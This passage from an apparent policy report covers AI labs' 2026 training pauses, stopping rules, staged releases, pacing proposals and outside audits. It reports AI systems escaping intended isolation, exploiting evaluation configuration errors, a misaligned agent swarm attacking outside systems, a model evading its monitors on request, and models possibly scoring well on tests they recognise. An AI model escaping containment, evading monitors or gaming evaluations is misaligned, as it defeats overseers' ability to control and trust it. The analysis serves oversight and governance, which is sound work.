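| One RL environment | Little, because training continues on the others | Time to inspect or repair a suspected fault | Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them |
| A class of tests | Knowledge of what the model can do | Protection for people whom a test might harm | Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models |
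| Internal access to one model | The model's help with the company's work | Time to study failures that appeared in use | OpenAI withdrew a model built for long tasks |
| A training run | Idle or redirected computing, and a later release | Time to secure the environment before the model becomes more capable | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run |
| All scaling | Revenue, competitive position and the benefits of better models | Time for safety research to catch up | None |

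OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a pause in internal access to a model. During limited use, the company saw failures that its pre-release evaluations had not captured. It withdrew access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. It also gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

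Pausing tests needs more care, because if training continues, the model may gain abilities that nobody is measuring. A developer that stops its cyber evaluations should therefore consider stopping training on cyber tasks too.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

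OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. On August 18, it said it was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, it said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

It is not entirely clear why OpenAI paused training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and that under its own framework it had committed to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. But the pause was apparently over by August 18, so it must have begun by about August 4, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until August 7. The attack is the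 more likely trigger, although the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

OpenAI also changed its stated conditions for restarting the large run. In August it wanted more evidence of alignment, but when it announced the restart it cited requirements for the training environment. It published good alignment results for Astra at the same time, but did not say what the smaller runs had shown. Outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have kept the large run on hold.

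The added monitoring may eventually delay training more than the pause. Suppose a run would normally take ten weeks, all its computing needs monitoring and the company has no spare capacity. If monitoring requires about 20% more computing, as OpenAI estimates, the run will take twelve weeks. That is the same delay as a two-week pause, but it recurs with every later run. The real delay may be smaller, because a company can add computing and the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

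OpenAI paused RL again in September, after a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with offline environments and stronger controls, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

### Anthropic's pauses

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments. Most RL had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others an updated version of the new classifier for escape attempts.

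The company had also restarted its cyber evaluations, with stronger isolation and live monitoring. While they were stopped, it searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its isolation software to reach forbidden external resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

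Anthropic had earlier given the impression that it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had probably already closed its higher-risk environments by then. Its pause was narrower than OpenAI's, since training continued on other environments, but it was still a pause for safety reasons.

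Anthropic had diverted more staff in the spring, before it knew of the incidents. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. The month-long freeze on changes to RL environments also began in April.

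Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better than a fixed end date, because a team that has not finished cannot return to its earlier work just by waiting. But Anthropic did not publish the criteria, and it acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it reported in July happened.

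### The parts of a stopping rule

A written rule must specify what triggers a stop, who decides, how fast they must act, what work stops and what evidence allows it to restart. Neither company's public description of its summer pause covers all five.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, followed by signs that Astra might be Critical | The incidents in cyber evaluations of its models |
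| Who decides | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| How fast | Immediately for some research work, with no start date for the RL pause | Undisclosed |
| What stops | RL on the latest models intended for release, the largest planned run, and research work below the new security standard | Higher-risk RL environments and cyber evaluations |
| Evidence for restart | New requirements in place, with no published results from the smaller runs | A new classifier in place, and human review or a better classifier for the remaining environments |

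OpenAI has a more specific rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

The 30 minutes begin with the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. So even when everything works, a model could act for an hour before anyone stops it. That is far better than the six days of the Hugging Face attack, but if 700 agents were running, as in that attack, an hour would give them 700 agent-hours, equivalent to more than 17 working weeks for one person.

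In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped two hours earlier. Developers should rehearse shutdowns on real training systems and give the person on duty a way to stop a run that does not depend on the automatic shutdown.

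A fuller rule might be that any unresolved alert about a security boundary stops the run, along with every other run that uses the same environment software. A safety officer on duty could order this without anyone else's approval. Training would resume when staff had found the cause, a red team had failed to reproduce the breach after the repair, and someone with no responsibility for the run's schedule had approved the restart. If staff could not find the cause within a set time, the run would return to a checkpoint from before the problem.

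Neither company described an outside check on its decision to restart, or any finding that would have made it extend the pause or abandon a run. Anthropic also did not say how many environments it had closed. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies stopped enough work or restarted too early.

### The open letter and Amodei's essays

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. Pacing within a company means that managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field needs processes that keep competition from lowering everyone's standards. Government and industry would have to coordinate this field-wide pacing, and outsiders would have to be able to verify it.

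On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it (Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text).

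The signatories were concerned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, with unpredictable effects on the speed of progress. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", as the letter put it (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for an immediate pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says they asked for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

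Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

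Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much about such dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He argues that they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

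Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

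Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has adopted a small speed limit of its own, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, and the delay may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed training its next flagship model until January.

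A 14-day wait does little while each generation of models takes months to build, but it could matter if that time shrinks. Suppose that each generation takes *T* days to build and that work on it cannot start until the previous model has finished its wait. The number of generations in a year is then

365 ÷ (*T* + 14).

If *T* is 90 days, the wait reduces the number of steps from about 4.1 to 3.5. If *T* is 7 days, the number falls from 52 to about 17. The number can never exceed 26, however fast the models become at building their successors. The wait does not limit the size of each step, and a company could keep using its older models for research in the meantime.

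*GPT-6 Astra*, a forum post that discusses a stronger successor trained in about a week, argues that short pauses in training will not matter very much if a company can move a generation ahead that quickly. A single two-week pause would indeed change little, but a two-week wait for every generation would slow such a company to a third of its speed.

### Obstacles to slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival. Continuing can give a company a lead if the others slow down and keep it from falling behind if they do not, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

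An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposes a way round this. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told and pause related work too. All of them resume only under set conditions, once the first developer has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. The scheme depends on evaluations that can detect the danger, so saturated tests would make the trigger for a pause less reliable.

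In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause AI development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). A centre at Fudan University in China noted that the proposal would require laboratories in several countries to stop together, because a pause by one would achieve much less.

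Verification is difficult because outsiders cannot see a training run. Even if a company stops a run, it can keep improving its data and software, then restart from a stronger position. Evaluators inside the company could see much of this work, which is why Amodei regards their access as the basis for any agreement.

Competition law is another problem because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to stop training might count as such an agreement. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A company can still pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but a joint commitment would be legally safer with explicit government permission.

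Foreign developers might not take part in a slowdown. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression. A slowdown in the United States alone would reduce that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

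The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested starting with rules inside the United States. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of ability. Such a rule would address competition from domestic rivals, but it would require tests that can detect when a model reaches that level.

Another question is who should be in charge of the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A leading company may be sincere about safety and still benefit from rules that slow its competitors.

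### The case against slowing

Slowing down could delay benefits that save lives. Amodei accepts this drawback, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that new treatments would save a million lives a year and that a slowdown delays them all by one year. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the slowdown saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a year of slower progress would lower that chance, and the effect would depend heavily on how researchers used the time. The delay may also lead to fewer deaths than in this example, because medical researchers could keep using existing models.

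Defenders need capable models too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If responsible companies slow down while attackers get better tools elsewhere, hospitals and software maintainers may become less safe. A developer can reduce this problem by pausing selectively. When OpenAI moved its suspended research to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

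The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objects more broadly that an AI regulator would be like a DMV, the US state office that issues driving licences. He says models would wait in long queues for approval and American companies would suffer because China would not adopt the same limits, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Queues are a real risk if a regulator has too few skilled evaluators. They are less of a risk when a company imposes a pause on itself after an incident.

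The two sides may disagree less about how fast AI should advance than about what will happen without limits. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that most of the letter's signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to. They hope to prevent a much more extreme acceleration once AI automates its own development. Someone who thinks this acceleration is unlikely will see a speed limit as having drawbacks and little benefit.

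### Safeguards that tighten as capabilities grow

Most of these proposals need someone to decide, often under pressure, that progress has become too fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a system in which faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. These rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and regulators can raise the requirement when credit grows unusually fast.

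Mehta's system would cover models that companies use internally. Companies would report dangerous findings to a government body, which would pass them to specialist groups with prepared responses. Three measures would determine how strict each model's safeguards had to be.

**Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40.

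A fully isolated model would score almost zero, however capable it was. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was supposed to be isolated, so its official score would have been low until it got out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. The scale is also relative, so if every company's models became more autonomous at the same rate, their values of *A* would not change and ECAR would not reflect the increase.

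**Cumulative Red-Team Hours** measures how thoroughly experts have tested the model. Each tester's hours count for more if the tester is independent and has deep access:

CRTH = the sum of *h* × *i* × *a* over all testers,

where *h* is hours, *i* is independence and *a* is access. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers who can examine the model's weights and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests. A thousand hours from a fully independent team with the lowest access would count as 200. A thousand hours from an internal team with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 would count as 500. A low total means that more is unknown about the model, so the safeguards have to be stricter. Mehta treats the weights as placeholders, and wants to discount hours that testers spend repeating one another's work.

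**The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. A low score would lead to more testing, an independent audit or a limit on how quickly the company could expand the model's use. This measure is the most vulnerable to the problems of existing evaluations, because a model that recognised the tests could score well and behave differently elsewhere.

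To follow the industry as a whole, the government body would track how fast the leading companies' combined ECAR was rising. It would also watch for models crossing danger thresholds and for rapid gains on tests of agents, which might reveal growth in autonomy that ECAR misses. The body would tighten requirements during a surge and relax them when progress slowed. Officials would have to respond publicly to the figures but would have the final say on how much to tighten.

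Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the measures, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Basel regulators responded with a rule that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta suggests standard scoring tables, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

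Mehta also acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors cannot check a model's capability the way they check a bank's accounts. AI can change within weeks, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend to banks whose buffers fail, but nothing comparable exists for containing a misaligned system that has spread. Officials could therefore place too much confidence in the figures.

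The proposal is untested, and the US agencies that Mehta suggests for the central role cannot compel companies to report. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and simulated emergencies, such as an attempted theft from a company or a sudden jump in capabilities at several companies at once. The exercises would measure how quickly participants responded with and without the new system.

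## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to a model and sets conditions for each step. If something goes wrong early, it affects fewer people and the developer can more easily withdraw the model.

No agreed standard defines the stages, but a careful release might look like this:

| Stage | Condition for entering it | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
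|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use by a small team | The model passes alignment tests, and staff have secured its weights and test environments | Whether it cheats, breaks rules or has abilities the tests missed | Nearly everything, by shutting the model down or returning to a checkpoint |
| Wider internal use on real work | Staff can explain any serious misbehaviour so far, and monitors cover every agent | How it fails in long, ordinary tasks | Access, but not easily the code or training data it has already produced |
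| Vetted partners | Partners pass identity and security checks and agree on permitted uses | How well its abilities work on real systems | Access, but not what partners have learned from it |
| Limited public access | Safeguards hold up under red-teaming, and staff can investigate reports quickly | How strangers misuse it, and how often safeguards block harmless work | Access, but not harm already done |
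| General release | The incident rate is acceptable for a far larger number of users, and defenders have had time to prepare | Rare failures and new kinds of misuse | Access to a hosted model, but not to published weights |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even after general release. When the export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic announced the same day that it was cutting off access to both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). But withdrawal at this stage can disrupt many users. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

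### Internal use is already deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper calls this deployment because the system is already doing real work, possibly with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than outside customers would get. Staff may also use it to help build the next model, so a model that secretly pursued its own goals could influence its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed. A company might also gain a great deal of power through internal deployment without governments noticing.

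Their paper makes five recommendations:

- Safety policies should cover internal use and require tests for hidden misaligned goals before it begins.
- Written rules should set out who may use each system and under what conditions.
- A dedicated team and an oversight board should supervise internal use.
- Companies should tell cleared staff and government agencies what the system can do and how they have made it safe.
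- Companies and governments should prepare emergency plans together.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards for AI that automates AI research. Two should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. By the paper's definition, a company has reached this point if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The first safeguard is that staff should understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests models. The second is that they should be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

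Developers should have the other two safeguards in place by the time agents can rapidly develop catastrophic abilities with little human help. They should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and they should be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of these practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits for clear signs of automation will probably be late.

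OpenAI has adopted some similar measures. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company also encrypted checkpoints and monitored every agent. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

But Clymer and colleagues want monitoring that works even against a model trying to defeat it, unless there is strong evidence that the model is trustworthy. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI's case for using Astra internally therefore depends heavily on Astra not trying to evade them unprompted, which is harder to establish than an inability to evade them.

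### Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI released Astra two days after deciding that it had reached the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days.

OpenAI released Astra's most advanced cyber functions more slowly. It gave them to a small group of testers first and planned to extend access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue. This tier gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Before approving applicants, OpenAI considers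 who they are, what they intend to do and whether they could strengthen security more widely.

In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model that it had trained to stay within the scope researchers set, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model is based on Astra.

Releasing functions separately lets most customers use a model before its riskiest abilities are ready for them. However, the public version may still contain the restricted abilities, so anyone who gets past its refusals and classifiers can use them early. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers use it with tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the developer interface stops.

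### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic spent longer at the partner stage. On April 7, 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

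By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which no developer was known to have. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start would be short.

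About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The release followed thousands of hours in which testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic's earlier announcement had given no measure of how strong the safeguards had to be, so readers could not tell how close the company was to meeting its own condition. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three access tiers, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

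### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws. It reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the reports. By November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The figures come from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the project has burdened maintainers while producing little of value.

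The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

The two counts also differ on recent progress. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

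| | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's wider count | 421 | 629 |

The ledger lists only 15 new fixes in two months, while the wider count includes 208. Even so, Anthropic added about 13 reports for every new patch. More than half of all the reports entered the ledger during those two months. Many maintainers were therefore still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, so the proportion fixed may rise.

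Many reports also turn out to be less serious than they first appear. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic cites a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The true positives also include bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix.

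Early access seems to help most when the people who find the flaws can also fix them. Mozilla could patch Firefox itself, whereas a volunteer maintainer has to check each report, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A company planning such a programme should therefore pay for reviewers and patch writers as well as access to the model. It should also base decisions about widening access on how many important systems have installed the patches rather than how many flaws have been found, because any unpatched flaw could still be exploited with the next capable model.

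### What 100,000 safe sessions can show

Suppose 500 vetted users each complete 200 sessions with a model, for a total of 100,000, and no serious incident occurs. If the sessions are independent, the developer can be 95% confident, by the zero-failure bound, that the incident rate is below about 3 per 100,000 sessions.

If the developer then allowed 100 million public sessions of the same kind, a thousand times as many as in the trial, up to 3,000 serious incidents would still be consistent with the trial. If the next stage is *k* times as large as a trial with no incidents, the bound allows about 3*k* incidents. Opening access gradually would limit the damage. A tenfold increase to a million sessions would allow about 30 incidents, and the developer could stop after the first.

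The bound is weaker if incidents depend mostly on who is using the model. The trial then contains only 500 independent observations, so up to 0.6% of similar users could be dangerous. At 200 sessions each, 100 million sessions would come from 500,000 people. As many as 3,000 of them could be dangerous, with 600,000 sessions between them.

Even this assumes that the public resembles the vetted users, but developers vet people to keep attackers out. Suppose that one person in 10,000 wants to use the model for serious harm. A random sample of 500 people would include no such person about 95% of the time, and a vetted sample is even less likely to include one. But 500,000 public users would include about 50. If those 50 had 10,000 sessions in total and the safeguards failed in 1% of them, there would be 100 serious incidents, and a trial without such users could not have revealed that failure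 rate.

The original bound also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only half, the bound doubles to 6,000 incidents in 100 million sessions. The trial is therefore evidence only that serious accidents are rare when trusted professionals use the model for similar work. To estimate how well the safeguards resist attackers, the developer needs red-teamers to try to break them.

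### Unequal access and pressure to move on

Vetting leaves out many people who need protection. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. The company chose them sensibly, since it estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a small hospital gets no early access to check its own systems, and depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws in time. Early partners that sell security products may also gain an advantage over competitors.

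Developers can also move through the stages too quickly to learn from them. OpenAI planned to give paying customers access to Astra only days after the first organisations, which is too soon to see how an agent behaves over weeks of work. When the company slowed Astra's development in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether its restraint would last under commercial pressure. Developers can make rushing less likely by publishing a minimum length for each stage and the evidence they need before moving on.

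Holding a model back too long is also a mistake, because attackers may already have a similar one while defenders are still waiting for access.

### Theft, copying and published weights

A staged release limits who can use a model through the developer's service, but the weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable checkpoint. A thief does not have to follow the stages or keep the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn that if AI can improve itself with little help, a stolen model could become more dangerous after the theft. Without stealing the weights, a customer can still collect a model's answers and use them to train another model, which the developer cannot switch off.

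Publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone permanently. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still good at hacking even though its training data had been filtered. If someone finds a dangerous ability next year, Moonshot can take down its own copy and release a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded or make anyone install the new version. It also learns much less from this stage than it would from a hosted service, because it cannot monitor how people use the model.

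Open weights have benefits that restricted access lacks. A volunteer maintainer can use the model without applying for access, and outside researchers can examine it closely. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI more widely may strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

A developer that wants these benefits could offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only as a final stage. Good results from the hosted service would not justify that step on their own, because they would depend partly on filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks. Before the developer publishes the weights, evaluators should fine-tune the model as an attacker could, to remove its refusals and restore the knowledge that the developer filtered out, and then test it.

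## Outside checks and legal duties

An outsider can rerun a test to check a developer's claim that a model scored below a threshold. If the developer cleared the model on judgement instead, the outsider has to see the evidence and ask whether someone with less at stake would have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI, for example, judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

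A company can be biased towards releasing a model even when everyone involved is honest. The people who decide have often spent months on the model, and every week of delay costs money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for inviting outside assessors, who can confirm safety claims, add independence to the methods and supply expertise.

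### What an outside assessor needs

An assessor needs five things to do this well:

- access to the models, records and staff that the company's own safety team relies on
- enough time to follow up on surprises
- independence, so that an unwelcome finding does not cost the assessor future work
- the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval
- someone who has to respond to them

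An assessor's access determines which claims they can check. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can look for jailbreaks but cannot find out whether the company monitors its own agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) therefore proposes that auditors examine companies' safety and security practices, with deep access to private information. It also proposes levels of assurance, so readers can distinguish a short audit from continuous checking.

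Outside assessors struggle to stay independent because companies control both the money and the access. A company can replace a paid assessor with a more lenient one the next year, and it can decline to invite even an unpaid assessor back. METR's investigators admitted worrying about not being invited back after the Hugging Face attack.

The right to publish lets other people check the assessor too, which is part of Cotra's argument for releasing the underlying evidence. OpenAI thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the evaluators meant to test, because tools and supporting software can change an agent's results.

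Under an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

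### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Outsiders have already had unusually deep access to OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that the two could read the company's code, internal documents, and monitor prompts and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

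They found gaps and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has since widened the coverage of its monitoring.

Testing a model through its public interface could not have revealed these gaps. But the exercise covered the monitoring system as it was on July 21, and the public account appeared three months later, after OpenAI had made changes. OpenAI also took part voluntarily, so the public benefited from its cooperation but had no right to it.

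### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to explain what they are looking at and to tell them where else to look. A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do this. The company said on October 9, 2026, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

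OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

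These accounts do not show what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. OpenAI may have had a good reason to act, but other employees may now tell assessors less because they are unsure what they are allowed to say. A company can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may share with each assessor and who decides doubtful cases. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, allows employees to share confidential information.

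### Whether companies act on outside findings

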